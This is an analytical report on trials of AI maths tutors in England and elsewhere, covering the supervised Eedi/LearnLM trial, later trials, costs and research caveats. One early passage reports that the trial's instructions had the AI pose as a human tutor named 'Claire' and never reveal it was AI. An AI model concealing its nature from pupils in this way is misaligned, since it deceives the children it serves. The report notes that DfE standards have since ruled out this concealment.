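*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the report on the trial by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, includes the instructions the AI would receive for an imaginary Year 9 pupil called Rose. Rose has to find the value of 2r² − 4r when r = −2. The answer is 8 + 8 = 16, but she picks −34. She could have worked out 2r² correctly as 8 and then read 4r as the number 42, which gives 8 − 42 = −34.

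Eedi's platform sends the AI model the question, Rose's answer, an explanation of the likely misconception, her year group and her predicted quiz score. The model must write one short line in British English, ask one question at a time and not give the answer. It might draft "What does 4r mean when r is −2?" A human tutor can approve the draft, edit it or write something else.

If Rose replies that it means 4 × −2, which is −8, the AI might next draft a question about what happens when she subtracts −8 from 8. Once she reaches 16, the tutor has to decide whether to have her explain her reasoning or send her back to the lesson, where she would try the original question again. The AI's drafts usually continued the conversation. In one real exchange, it drafted a request for a pupil to explain a correct answer in their own words, and the tutor replaced this with a one-sentence explanation.

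The instructions also told the model to pose as a human tutor called Claire and never to use the words "bot" or "AI". Pupils had agreed to take part knowing that tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same whether or not the AI was drafting. This made the comparison fairer, because pupils couldn't try harder or give up sooner in response to knowing they were talking to a machine. The DfE's safety standards have since ruled out this kind of concealment, and pupils may respond differently when they know they are using an AI tool.

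### How the 2025 trial worked

The trial ran for seven weeks, from 13 May to 30 June 2025, with 165 pupils in Years 9 and 10 whose classes already used Eedi for an hour a week. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive only static hints, which are short pre-written messages about the misconception behind a wrong answer, and the other 74 to receive tutoring by online chat. Each time a mistake by one of these 74 triggered a tutoring session, the platform randomly assigned either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM with a human supervisor. LearnLM was a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model with extra training for teaching.

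The same 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, ran the human sessions and supervised the AI ones, and the same pupils received both kinds of tutoring. Any difference between the human and AI sessions is therefore unlikely to come from one group having abler pupils or better tutors. But because pupils switched between the two, the trial can't show what effect a term with the AI tutor would have.

The schools were varied but not especially poor. The share of pupils eligible for free school meals ranged from 12% to 26% across the schools, so the poorest was about average for an English secondary school. The report gives no separate results for disadvantaged pupils.

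### What the pupils got right

The table shows the percentage of pupils who succeeded after each kind of help, adjusted for how well they had done on Eedi before the trial. The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true figure under the researchers' statistical model.

| Help after a mistake | Same question, second attempt | Any later question in the unit | First question on the next topic |
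|---|---|---|---|
| Static hint | 65.4% (63.8 to 66.9) | 86.8% (85.7 to 88.0) | 56.2% (54.2 to 58.2) |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% (88.5 to 93.6) | 94.9% (92.6 to 96.8) | 60.7% (55.8 to 65.4) |
| Supervised LearnLM | 93.0% (90.4 to 95.3) | 95.4% (93.1 to 97.1) | 66.2% (61.1 to 71.2) |
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 66.7% | 25% |

Both kinds of tutoring were clearly better than hints at helping pupils correct the original mistake. This is the easiest test to pass, because the pupil has just discussed that question with a tutor.

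The researchers counted a misconception as resolved if the pupil got any later question in the unit right. This definition is generous, because two in three pupils who guessed every time would meet it. A pupil who guesses has a one in three chance on the second attempt, since one wrong option is already out. On the new question, the chances are one in four on the first attempt and one in three on the second. The probability of failing all three times is therefore 2/3 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/3.

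The last column is the most useful, because it measures transfer to a question the pupil hadn't discussed with anyone. Pupils did 5.5 percentage points better after supervised LearnLM than after a human tutor alone, with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that the AI sessions were better. An advantage is therefore likely, but the difference would not be statistically significant in a conventional test. Pupils who had needed no help on the previous topic got 69.0% right, so those who had worked with LearnLM had nearly caught up.

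The advantage amounts to about 18 correct answers (5.5% of 328), since only 328 LearnLM sessions and 376 human ones counted towards the last column. A session counted only if the pupil reached the next topic on the same day, which happened after 70% of LearnLM sessions and 75% of human ones. If the longer AI conversations left some slower pupils without time for the next topic, their exclusion would slightly inflate LearnLM's result.

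The comparison with hints rests mainly on 74 pupils with tutors and 91 without, who together gave thousands of answers. The analysis seems to treat each answer as separate evidence, so its uncertainty intervals are probably too narrow. The researchers also counted a session as a hint if the pupil cancelled before a tutor sent anything, which could make tutoring look better if less motivated pupils cancelled more often. These problems couldn't plausibly explain the 26-point gap on the second attempt, but they matter more for the smaller gaps on the next topic.

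Google and Eedi both have an interest in a good result, and their staff designed the trial and analysed the data. They published the intervals, listed every factual error they found, and called the trial exploratory. The headline of Eedi's press release was less cautious, saying that AI tutoring with a human in the loop "outperforms human only support". When a reader objected online that the difference wasn't significant, a reply on Eedi's newsletter conceded that the interval included zero but argued that the evidence pointed to a substantial benefit and made a small harm unlikely. That is a fair reading of the results, but it is a weaker claim than the headline made.

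The trial compares well with most research on AI in schools. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence among more than 800, and Eedi says its trial was one of them. Much of the research reviewed shares the trial's weakness of measuring only short-term results.

### Did the AI ask better questions?

Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, suggests that the result may be due to how LearnLM and the tutors dealt with mistakes. LearnLM had instructions to ask questions that would make pupils find their own mistakes, while experienced tutors tended to spot the misconception and fix it quickly. A quick fix would be enough for pupils to get the same question right, but working out the mistake themselves might help them more on the next topic. One tutor said the AI gave the kind of feedback they would like to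 give "if I had more time".

The interviews support this. All five tutors interviewed brought up the AI's questioning without being asked. One said that before the trial, "my main goal was to identify their misconception myself". Tutors were also under time pressure, because they often handled several chats at once and didn't want to leave pupils waiting.

Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes similar results from an American trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests messages to human tutors during chats. The trial involved 1,000 primary school pupils. Tutors who had the suggestions were 10 percentage points more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking, and their pupils were four points more likely to master a topic. That second gain reached nine points among pupils of weaker or less experienced tutors. But the tutors also got other kinds of suggestions, so this trial doesn't isolate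 the effect of questions either.

Other explanations fit the Eedi result just as well. LearnLM sessions averaged 5.1 minutes and human ones 3.9, so pupils got about 30% more time for each mistake. A second reader also checked every LearnLM message, but not the messages human tutors wrote themselves. A commenter raised the point about checking in response to *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, a favourable piece by No More Marking, an English marking and assessment company. The result could also be due to chance.

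Groot also gave a different explanation in The 74's *AI tutors, with a little human help, offer ‘reliable’ instruction, study finds*, where she said the key was detailed information about what each pupil had studied over the previous 20 weeks. The instructions in the trial report contain much less. They include a predicted quiz score, which could reflect a pupil's history, but tutors noticed that the AI didn't recognise pupils it had helped before.

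To separate these explanations, researchers could ask some human tutors to use only questions, in sessions as long as the AI's. They could also analyse the messages they already have. The LearnLM team didn't report how many questions each kind of tutor asked, or whether pupils did worse on the next topic when a supervisor cut the questioning short. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) distinguishes explaining a pupil's particular error from questioning the pupil until they correct it. LearnLM received both an explanation of the error and instructions to ask questions, so its results can't show which mattered more.

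### What the human supervisors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged, or 76.4% counting those in which they altered only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. Even at this high approval rate, tutors changed about two of the roughly eight AI messages in a typical conversation.

The largest group of edits, 44.3%, adjusted the pace, often because the AI kept questioning a pupil who had already understood. One tutor said that pupils "just got frustrated" and lost interest. Without these edits, some pupils might have closed the chat. Another 33.6% of edits made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% changed its tone. Liz Cohen, who wrote a book about American tutoring schemes, told The 74 that tutoring by AI alone favours pupils who already want to work, while frustrated ones give up more easily. This matters for England's plan because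 it is aimed at pupils who are on average well behind.

The tutors found no harmful content in LearnLM's drafts and errors in only five of them (0.14%). One draft misstated the highest common factor of 6 and 9, one used a Chinese word for "triangle" in an English sentence, and three got details of the exchange wrong, such as which answer the pupil had chosen. The tutors corrected all five before pupils saw them.

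The true number of errors could be higher. After the trial, tutors searched for mistakes only among the messages that supervisors had edited or rewritten, so they would have missed any wrong message that a supervisor approved unchanged. Nobody inserted deliberate mistakes, which would be a simple way to find out how many the supervisors catch.

No More Marking estimated that an unsupervised chatbot with the same error rate would give each pupil about 12 wrong messages a year, assuming 50 messages in each of five maths lessons a week. The 74 pupils in the tutoring group used Eedi's tutor far less, with 971 sessions in seven weeks, or about two a week each. At that rate, with eight messages a session and 35 weeks a year, a pupil would get less than one wrong message a year.

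Rare but serious failures are harder to rule out. The trial found no harmful messages among 3,617, which is consistent with a true rate as high as about one in 1,200. If 450,000 pupils each received 560 messages a year, that rate would produce roughly 200,000 harmful drafts a year. The real number is probably far lower, but a trial this small can't establish that.

No pupil in the trial used the AI without supervision, so the trial can't show that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own", although Stanford SCALE took the results to suggest this. *StudentBench* (2026) tested unsupervised AI tutors and found that they matched human ones, but its students were preparing for the GRE, an American exam for entry to postgraduate courses.

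### What the supervision costs

Tutors in the trial moved between supervising and tutoring within the same hour, so the researchers couldn't measure how much time the AI saved. They ran a small simulation afterwards. Six tutors did their normal job while six others played pupils and opened a new chat every minute, until the first group could no longer keep up. Tutors managed an average of 2.3 chats at once on their own and 3.5 with LearnLM.

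Because the AI conversations were longer, the gain in output was smaller than those numbers suggest:

2.3 × 60 ÷ 3.9 = 35.4 sessions an hour for a tutor alone

3.5 × 60 ÷ 5.1 = 41.2 sessions an hour for a tutor supervising LearnLM

At £35.29 an hour, the average price of an online tutor, the cost per session falls from £0.997 to £0.861, a saving of 13.6%. The AI accounts for less than half a penny of the £0.861, and the tutor's time accounts for the rest. A cheaper model would therefore save almost nothing while a human still reads every message.

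Even these figures are optimistic, because they are for tutors working at the limit of what they could handle and exclude training, management and time spent waiting for a pupil to make a mistake. At 41 sessions an hour with eight messages each, a supervisor has about 11 seconds to read the pupil's reply, check the AI's draft and correct it, which few people could do carefully all day.

The same figures give a rough cost for the government's plan. Suppose 450,000 pupils each have two sessions a week for 35 weeks, as they might if they used Eedi for one maths lesson a week:

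450,000 × 2 × 35 = 31.5 million sessions

31.5 million × £0.861 = about £27 million a year

This is about £60 per pupil, roughly a tenth of the cost of 15 hours of one-to-one tuition. But most of the saving comes from keeping the conversations short and having each tutor handle several at once, which human tutors can do without AI for about £31 million for the same number of sessions. Pupils would also get only about six hours of tutoring a year.

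Finding enough supervisors would be harder than paying for them. The sessions would take about 765,000 hours of supervision. Even if those hours were spread evenly over 25 hours of lessons a week, they would fully occupy nearly 900 tutors. The number needed would be much higher, because demand would peak at popular lesson times and the plan also covers English, science and languages. Eedi had about 25 tutors when Groot spoke to The 74, and she said wider access would take "an army of tutors".

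Having a person approve every message could work nationally for brief help in one subject, but it would need a large staff, and the AI would do little to reduce that need. Eedi wants to let the AI run by itself and alert a person when a conversation goes wrong. This could greatly cut the cost, because most conversations would need no human time. It would also remove the human edits that were part of the treatment in the 2025 trial, so that trial's results might not apply.

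In *Building an AI tutor with Google DeepMind*, an episode of the Mr Barton Maths Podcast, Groot argues that the fair comparison for an AI tutor is one tired teacher trying to help 30 pupils, rather than a tutor who knows the child well. On that view, an unsupervised AI tutor could be worse than a supervised one and still be worth having. To test this, researchers would need to compare an unsupervised AI tutor with ordinary lessons, and ideally with a supervised version too.

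A US trial may provide better figures on cost. Eedi's *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate* (2026) describes a year-long trial with at least 500 pupils in two school districts. The tutor remains under human supervision, and the trial will measure what the programme costs to run.

### The larger trial in 2026

Eedi and Google DeepMind began a second UK trial in April 2026. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the public registration of its design, planned for about 1,200 pupils in Years 8 to 10 at 10 schools. At the launch, Eedi reported 1,525. Each pupil stays in one group throughout:

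| Help after a mistake | Pupils planned |
|---|---|
| Eedi's standard videos and practice questions | 225 |
| Supervised AI that knows the question and the likely misconception | 375 |
| Supervised AI that also knows the pupil's history | 375 |
| Human tutor alone | 225 |

This fixes two of the main weaknesses of the first trial. Pupils get the same kind of help for a whole term, so its effects can build up, and the main outcome is measured with an independent test, STAR Maths, which they take before and after. The test adjusts its difficulty to the pupil's answers. The researchers will also look at shorter-term results, including whether pupils can answer a similar "check-out" question after getting help.

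The AI with more information could produce better hints, for instance by linking a pupil's trouble with a graph to an earlier problem with negative numbers. Eedi says it withholds pupils' names, ages, gender and ethnicity, because researchers at Stanford found that an AI feedback tool gave Black students more praise and softer criticism when it knew their ethnicity. Groot predicted that the AI with more information would do best, the other AI version and the human tutors would be about level, and the standard content would come last.

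Even so, the trial may be too small to show whether her prediction is right. Eedi designed it mainly to compare the two AI versions and calculated a 58.6% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between them, or 99.2% for 0.2 SD. If the extra pupils who joined were spread in the same proportions, the chance of detecting 0.1 SD would rise to about 69%, still below the usual target of 80%.

The trial is less able to show whether an AI tutor beats ordinary materials or matches a human tutor, which is what ministers need to know. The groups with standard content and human tutors are smaller, so with the planned numbers the trial has about a 47% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between either of them and one AI group. A finding of "no significant difference" between the AI and human tutors would therefore not show that they were equally good.

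The trial also has no group with unsupervised AI. Tutors rotate between the groups from day to day, so they may learn questions from the AI and use them when they work alone, as some said they did in 2025. This would make any advantage the AI had look smaller.

Eedi first expected to publish results in the summer of 2026 and later said September. Its news page listed none in late October. A delay of a few months is common after a school trial and doesn't mean the results were bad. Eedi has promised to publish them whatever they are. It says an independent team is doing the analysis, although the lead investigator listed on the registration works for Eedi Labs.

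The AI tutor trial lasted only a term, so it could also have missed a real benefit. Eedi's ordinary platform, without the AI tutor, took far longer to show results. In a two-year trial with 3,448 Year 7 pupils in 20 schools, independent evaluators found no clear difference from the control group after six months, but an effect of 0.17 SD after 12 months, 0.46 after 18 and 0.30 after 24. Most control schools were using other maths software rather than just paper worksheets. A second trial of the platform found a smaller effect that wasn't significant, which Eedi attributes to only a third of teachers using the platform in class.

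### The trial with low-income pupils

The third UK trial covers the 2026-27 school year and comes closest to answering the government's question. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials of anti-poverty policies, set out the original plan in *Bridging the Gap*. The trial would compare about 236 classes, with 5,900 pupils in total, and look particularly at pupils from low-income families.

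The trial has since grown to 28 schools and about 15,000 pupils in Years 7 to 9, according to *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026), its registration by a Harvard researcher. The researchers randomised whole year groups, so a school might use Eedi in Year 8 while Years 7 and 9 carry on as usual. Classmates are therefore always in the same trial group, though a teacher who takes several year groups could still carry ideas from one to another. Of the 84 year groups, 42 have Eedi and 42 don't, with equal numbers in each school year.

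Pupils will take STAR Maths, and the researchers committed in advance to reporting separate results by family income. This improves on the 2025 trial, which did not separate results by income. Year 9 is the only year group in both the new trial and the Pioneer Programme, which covers two year groups.

The trial should detect an average effect of 0.17 to 0.24 SD, or two to three months' progress, depending on how much scores differ between year groups. If the AI version does only as well as the ordinary platform did after a year, its effect will be at the bottom of that range.

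A positive result would also leave open how much the AI contributed. Pupils in the treatment group get the whole Eedi platform, and their teachers get emails with class information and teaching tips. The control group gets none of this. Because the ordinary platform has raised scores before, the result could be positive even if the AI conversations added nothing.

Pupils in the treatment group will use Eedi until the end of June 2027, and the study is registered to end in December, so results could arrive around the government's deadline. The trial also tests a different kind of AI tutor from the one Eedi tested in 2025. The AI starts a conversation after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins if the pupil asks for one, but the registration doesn't describe a human checking each message.

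## Chatbot tutors working alone: the Cambridge and Turkish studies

In the 2025 Eedi trial, a qualified teacher read every message from the AI tutor before a pupil saw it. Few schools could pay for that, so most pupils would probably use the government's tools with nobody checking the replies. Studies of AI tutors working alone have had mixed results. At an English sixth-form college, students with an AI tutor reported more effort than students with a teacher, but solved fewer problems. In an older trial in Turkey, pupils who practised with a plain chatbot scored 17% lower in an exam taken without it than pupils who had never had one.

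### A chatbot, a teacher and a search engine

Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan, of the University of Cambridge's Faculty of Education, ran the English experiment and published it in the British Journal of Educational Technology in 2026. They recruited students aged 16 to 18 at one college and randomly assigned each to one of three kinds of help with hard maths questions. The first group had an AI tutor from Khan Academy, an American non-profit that offers free lessons and exercises. The second had one-to-one help from a teacher, and the third had a web search engine with its AI features switched off.

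The AI tutor in Ennion's (2025) *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* was Tutor Me, a simplified version of Khan Academy's Khanmigo. Students could attempt as many as they liked of eight questions, which were split into two sections. Ennion made the questions gradually harder and set them above the level expected of the students at A level, the exams that students in England usually take at 18.

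Zhang (2026) reports in *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that each section lasted 20 minutes. The AI tutor and the teacher gave hints and left the students to find the answers. The students then rated their effort, their stress and the difficulty of the questions. They also picked from a set of hypothetical future questions, which showed how willing they were to take on more hard problems.

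The teacher's students solved the most problems overall. They also reported the largest drop in difficulty from the first round to the second, even though the questions got harder. Students with the AI tutor reported significantly more effort after the second round than the teacher's students did. Afterwards, 19.2% of the students with the AI tutor said they felt stressed, compared with 5.8% of those with the teacher and 32% of those with web search. Willingness to take on challenges didn't differ significantly between the groups, and depended mainly on how much a student had liked challenges at the start.

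Ennion thinks the AI tutor helped students keep going, while the teacher was better at noticing confusion and frustration and adjusting the help. But a high effort rating doesn't necessarily favour the AI, because a student who gets a clear explanation at the right moment doesn't have to try as hard. That would also fit the finding that the teacher's students thought the second round was easier. In *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, a commentary on the paper, Downes (2026) offers two explanations for that finding. Human tutors may be better at motivating and challenging students, or machines may provide a different kind of support.

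### What one college and 149 students can show

Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the researchers had answers from only 149 students, about 50 in each group. A study that small can reliably detect only effects of about 0.56 SD or more, well above the five months' progress (0.4 SD) that ministers cite for human tutors. The AI tutor could therefore have made students noticeably more willing to take on challenges without this study detecting it.

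The stress figures are based on small numbers of students. The percentages match 10 of 52 students with the AI tutor, 3 of 52 with the teacher and 16 of 50 with web search, and the three group sizes add up to the 154 questionnaires that the researchers analysed. If the AI tutor and the teacher were equally stressful, the 13 stressed students in those two groups would still split at least as unevenly as 10 to 3 about 7% of the time by chance. The gap between the teacher and web search is much less likely to be due to chance.

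Ennion's grant paid for "a human teacher", which suggests that one person gave all the human help. If so, the experiment compared one AI tutor with one teacher, and a less skilled teacher might not have beaten the software. The researchers point out that results from one college may not apply elsewhere. The students were also at least two years older than the Year 9 and 10 pupils for whom the government wants tools, and the questions were far beyond GCSE level.

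The AI tutor is also out of date, because Ennion had finished collecting data by August 2025. A newer model might detect confusion more reliably, but it would still rely on what a student types, while a teacher may also notice a long silence or a sigh.

A larger gap in the evidence is that students had their helper in both rounds, and the measures Ennion lists don't include a later test without help. The number of problems solved therefore doesn't show whether the teacher's students learned the most or the teacher simply gave better hints.

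A few days later, Cambridge University Press & Assessment, the university's publishing and exams business, announced a study with a similar conclusion in *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (1 December 2026). The study appears to be separate from Ennion and McLellan's. Its researchers found that teaching maths with AI was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. One AI tool struggled to give pupils high-quality feedback, according to Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026), and the researchers called the evidence base for AI tutors "lacking".

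### The Turkish trial

The best-known experiment that did take the AI away before testing pupils dates from the autumn of 2023. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, several of them at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, ran it with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school and published the results as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025).

The trial had four maths sessions of 90 minutes. In each one, a teacher first went over a topic the class had already covered. Pupils then practised with whatever help their group was allowed, and finally sat an exam on the same material with no help at all. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to three groups:

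- The **control group** practised with their notes and textbooks.
- The **plain chatbot group** also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in a window much like ChatGPT's.
- The **hint-giving tutor group** had the same model with instructions to give hints and hold back the answer. For every problem, the researchers also supplied it with the correct solution and with teachers' notes on common mistakes.

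The table shows how each AI group's average score compared with the control group's.

| Group | Practice, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

These percentages are relative to the control group's score. If the control group had averaged 30 marks out of 100 in both practice and the exam, the plain chatbot group would have averaged about 44 in practice and the hint-giving tutor group about 68. In the exam, the plain chatbot group would have averaged about 25 and the hint-giving tutor group close to 30.

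Pupils with the plain chatbot often just asked it for the answer. It lowered their exam results, but they didn't think it had. Pupils with the hint-giving tutor believed it had improved their exam results, although it hadn't.

News reports didn't always separate the two kinds of AI. Axios' *Findings from new AI tutor study could shape Bay Area classrooms* (2024) opened with the claim that high school students who prepare for maths exams with generative AI do worse than those who don't. That was true of students who used the plain chatbot but not of those who used the hint-giving tutor, which is much closer to what the government is asking companies to build.

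The hint-giving tutor's result is still discouraging. Teachers had prepared it for every problem, and pupils got more than twice as much right while using it, yet they learned no more than classmates with a textbook. However, each topic got only one session, and the exam came straight afterwards. The trial can't show whether pupils would have done better than those classmates after a term, or remembered more a month later.

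### Cognitive offloading

The most likely explanation for the plain chatbot's results is cognitive offloading, or letting the tool do the thinking. Kenney's examples are having it recall a fact, plan an essay, reason through a problem or draft a paragraph.

Suppose a Year 10 pupil has to solve x² + 5x + 6 = 0 by factorising. The hard part is finding two numbers that multiply to 6 and add up to 5. They are 2 and 3, so the equation becomes (x + 2)(x + 3) = 0, and x is −2 or −3. A pupil who asks a chatbot to factorise the left-hand side can easily work out both answers from the brackets and get full marks. But they haven't practised finding the two numbers, so they may not know how to start x² + 7x + 12 = 0 in an exam.

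Offloading a step does no harm if the task isn't meant to teach it. A pupil who is learning how pressure depends on force and area loses little by using a calculator for the division, and it could even help by freeing attention for the physics. But the same step may be what another lesson is meant to teach, so a tutoring tool has to adjust its help to what the pupil is supposed to be learning.

Offloading also explains why gains during practice can mislead. Pupils have the AI's help in practice but not in the exam, so if the AI takes over part of the work, their practice scores rise immediately and their exam scores can fall. In Turkey, pupils using either of the two AI tools scored well above the textbook group in practice. In the exam, one AI group scored level with the textbook group and the other scored lower.

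Practice scores could therefore mislead schools and officials judging the new tools. A teacher who sees a class answering twice as many questions correctly would naturally think the software was working, and the company could report the same figure to the government in good faith. Rules against doing pupils' thinking for them, like those in the DfE's safety standards, should reduce the problem, but the hint-giving tutor had a similar rule and its practice scores were the most misleading.

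More recent data suggest that offloading happens outside experiments too. FutureEd, an education think tank at Georgetown University, describes a June 2026 preprint by Rismanchian and colleagues, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, on how students' maths results changed after ChatGPT came out. The share of word problems that students answered correctly fell from about 80% to about 60% on supervised placement tests but rose in unsupervised work. Results on graphing problems, which are harder to hand to a chatbot, did not decline.

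That last detail makes the pandemic a less likely explanation, because lost schooling should have hurt graphing as well. But students were not randomly assigned to use ChatGPT, so something else could still have affected word problems in particular. These students were also presumably using ordinary chatbots, which give answers on request.

### Does an old chatbot's result still count?

GPT-4, released in March 2023, often got school maths wrong. In the Turkish trial, the plain version answered correctly only about half the time, so pupils were copying unreliable answers. By 2025 AI was much more accurate, and the tutors in the Eedi trial found hardly any errors in its drafts.

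A more accurate chatbot would teach fewer pupils a wrong method, but it could make offloading worse, because pupils who rarely see it make mistakes have less reason to check its working. The offloading behind the 17% figure can happen with newer models too, but the figure is a poor forecast of how a current chatbot would affect exam scores, and the actual effect could be larger or smaller.

### What researchers have found since

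Stanford's AI Hub for Education counted 52 papers with causal evidence in its November 2026 review, up from 20 in its March edition. Research on AI for students grew faster than research on AI for teachers. Five of the new studies on students took place in American schools, while the March edition had no such studies. But the reviewers warned against assuming that the findings apply across American schools, and applying them to English schools requires a further assumption.

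That review covers research up to June 2026, and a large trial of Khanmigo was published in August. *One Click Away* (2026) describes two years of research in 18 Tennessee middle schools, which typically teach pupils aged 11 to 14. Randomly chosen pupils used Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their schools' existing daily sessions for pupils who needed extra help with maths. The researchers had set Khanmigo to coach pupils rather than give answers.

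Pupils assigned to the software gained about 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, or one month's progress. The researchers estimate that a full year of active participation would have produced a gain of 0.14 SD. The gain among all assigned pupils is close to the better results of the National Tutoring Programme, and software costs far less than human tutors. But the gains were similar to those from Khan Academy's exercises without any AI. *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) says in its subheading that the study found "no extra benefits from AI".

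One reason may be that pupils seldom messaged Khanmigo. Although 96% tried it at least once, the typical pupil sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised. When they made a mistake in an exercise, they asked it for help in only 17% of sessions. Many messages were just an answer or a click on a suggested prompt. A tutor that doesn't do pupils' work for them is safer than the plain chatbot in Turkey, but pupils learn nothing from it if they ignore it.

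*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, reports a better result from another Tennessee experiment, in Hamilton County, which tested an AI maths tutor called Numi. One of the researchers, Alp Sungu, had also worked on the Turkish trial. Pupils without the AI could see a worked example after getting a problem wrong, while Numi took pupils through their own mistake step by step. According to FutureEd, the researchers think this helped because a pupil can skim a worked example and move on without finding out what went wrong.

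This is similar to Eedi's tutor, which also deals with a particular mistake when the pupil has a reason to care about it. Khanmigo was available then too, but pupils usually had to ask for help. The comparison is only suggestive, since the programs, pupils and tests all differed. Researchers could easily test the effect of this difference directly by having one tutor start by itself for half the pupils and wait for a question from the rest.

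Teachers can also make pupils engage. In a 2026 trial in Sierra Leone, researchers tested Gemini's Guided Learning, a mode of Google's chatbot that takes learners through a topic with questions instead of just giving answers. They found an effect of 0.258 SD, or about three months' progress. Teachers led the lessons, so they could set the task and keep pupils working. The trial is therefore weak evidence about pupils using the software alone at home. Schools in Sierra Leone also have far fewer resources than English ones, so a chatbot may add more there.

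Studies of university students have had mixed results. The most worrying is a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a large public university in the United States. Bartanen (2026) quotes its abstract in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* Comparing sections of the same course, the researchers found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and activity on the university's online learning system by 0.90 SD. Estimated losses were greater for students who were the first in their family to go to university.

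The researchers suggest that the tutor may have displaced other learning activities. This risk differs from offloading, because a student could think hard in every conversation with the AI and still learn less by skipping the reading. The risk would apply to England's plan if schools let software replace effective lessons or homework. However, the trial involved only 30 instructors, so if the researchers assigned the tutor class by class, a few strict or generous markers could have strongly influenced the result. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts the trial with a study by the same researcher in which a little maths practice with AI seemed to help struggling middle-school pupils.

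Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit even from ordinary AI with no special instructions for teaching. They had 211 undergraduates learn an unfamiliar technical topic and write about it, some with AI and some without. Those with AI scored 0.25 SD higher on tests, and the gain was still there a week later, partly because they had spent less time writing and more time looking for information. The tests were about the topic, but in an English lesson, where writing is the skill being taught, offloading the writing to AI could have done harm.

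### The EEF's three trials

None of these studies tested current AI on pupils aged 13 to 15 in English schools, using an exam taken some time after the pupils had stopped using the AI. On 27 November 2026, the Education Endowment Foundation announced three randomised trials that should come much closer to doing this. The trials follow from the £2.5 million research fund it opened in June, and will focus particularly on disadvantaged pupils. The foundation is now recruiting mainstream state secondary schools for fieldwork in the spring and summer of 2027.

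| Who runs it | Pupils and subject | What it compares | How it measures learning | Schools sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verian | Year 9 maths homework | Gemini's Guided Learning for six weeks, or usual homework support | Test in class | Up to 51 |
| Behavioural Insights Team | Year 10 science revision | Guided mode of Copilot or Gemini, standard mode, or no AI | Test without help, one to two weeks after a revision session | Up to 63 |
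| University of Leeds, with University College London and the National Centre for Social Research | Year 9 biology | Learning with or without AI tools | Test of learning and retention about three weeks later | Up to 20 |

The science trial comes closest to repeating the Turkish one. It also compares a plain chatbot, a guided one and no AI, but it uses current models and a delayed test. If pupils with the plain chatbot do worst, offloading will still be a problem even with models that get the science right. If both AI groups do better than the pupils who revised without AI, the Turkish result will seem much more likely to have been due to the models of the time.

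Verian's trial concerns homework, the example Susan Acland-Hood gave MPs of how pupils would use the tools. It will also test how well Guided Learning works without a teacher leading the lesson, whereas teachers led the lessons in Sierra Leone. The control group will get their usual support, which for many pupils already includes AI. The foundation cites a National Literacy Trust survey in which 66.5% of 13- to 18-year-olds used AI to support their literacy and learning. If pupils in the control group do their homework with ChatGPT, the trial will show whether a guided tool is better than what they already use, which is arguably what schools need to know.

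If Verian randomised 51 whole schools, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.22 SD or more, under the assumptions used earlier for the Testbed. That is between two and three months' progress, and six weeks of better homework would rarely raise test scores that much. Randomising within schools would let researchers detect a smaller gain, but with more risk that pupils in the control group would use the tool too.

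The Leeds team will also study whether pupils can judge when to hand a task to AI. Pupils in the Turkish study couldn't, since those who relied on the plain chatbot didn't realise it had hurt their results. If Year 9 pupils are no better at this, a tool can't depend on their judgement of how much help they need.

The three trials cover the same year groups as the Pioneer Programme, but they test general products from Google and Microsoft, not the tools the eight companies are developing. The results may also come too late to shape those tools. The Pioneer contracts end in March 2027, when some of the fieldwork may not yet have started. If the last pupils sit their tests in June or July and the analysis takes several months, the findings will arrive around the end of 2027, by which time schools are supposed to have the tools. Companies could still change their software afterwards, and the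 DfE could change its rules on offloading.

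## Maths-Whizz and the problem of low use

The EEF is still recruiting schools for those trials, but it already has a result for an older kind of tutoring software. In a randomised trial published in June 2026, Maths-Whizz, which chooses maths lessons to suit each pupil, gave English primary pupils about one month's additional progress. They used it for 32 minutes a week on average, well below the recommended 45 to 60. In an American study of an AI reading tutor, more than four in ten of the pupils meant to use it on their own never logged in.

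### How the program adapts

*Evaluation of Whizz Education*, the trial plan by Sahasranaman, Aston and colleagues, explains how Maths-Whizz works. Each pupil starts with a diagnostic test, which produces an overall "Maths Age" and a separate age for each topic. A nine-year-old might match a typical nine-year-old in shape but a typical seven-year-old in fractions, and would then get easier lessons on fractions. The lessons within a topic come in a fixed order. Each has a page that introduces the idea, an exercise of about ten questions with help available, and a test of about five questions, which the pupil has to pass to move on.

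Maths-Whizz essentially applies rules to a stored library of lessons, though the researchers call it AI-enabled. If a pupil thinks 0.35 is bigger than 0.4 because 35 is bigger than 4, a chatbot can ask for the pupil's reasoning and respond to it, whereas Maths-Whizz registers the wrong answers, offers the help stored with the exercise and keeps the pupil on that lesson until they pass.

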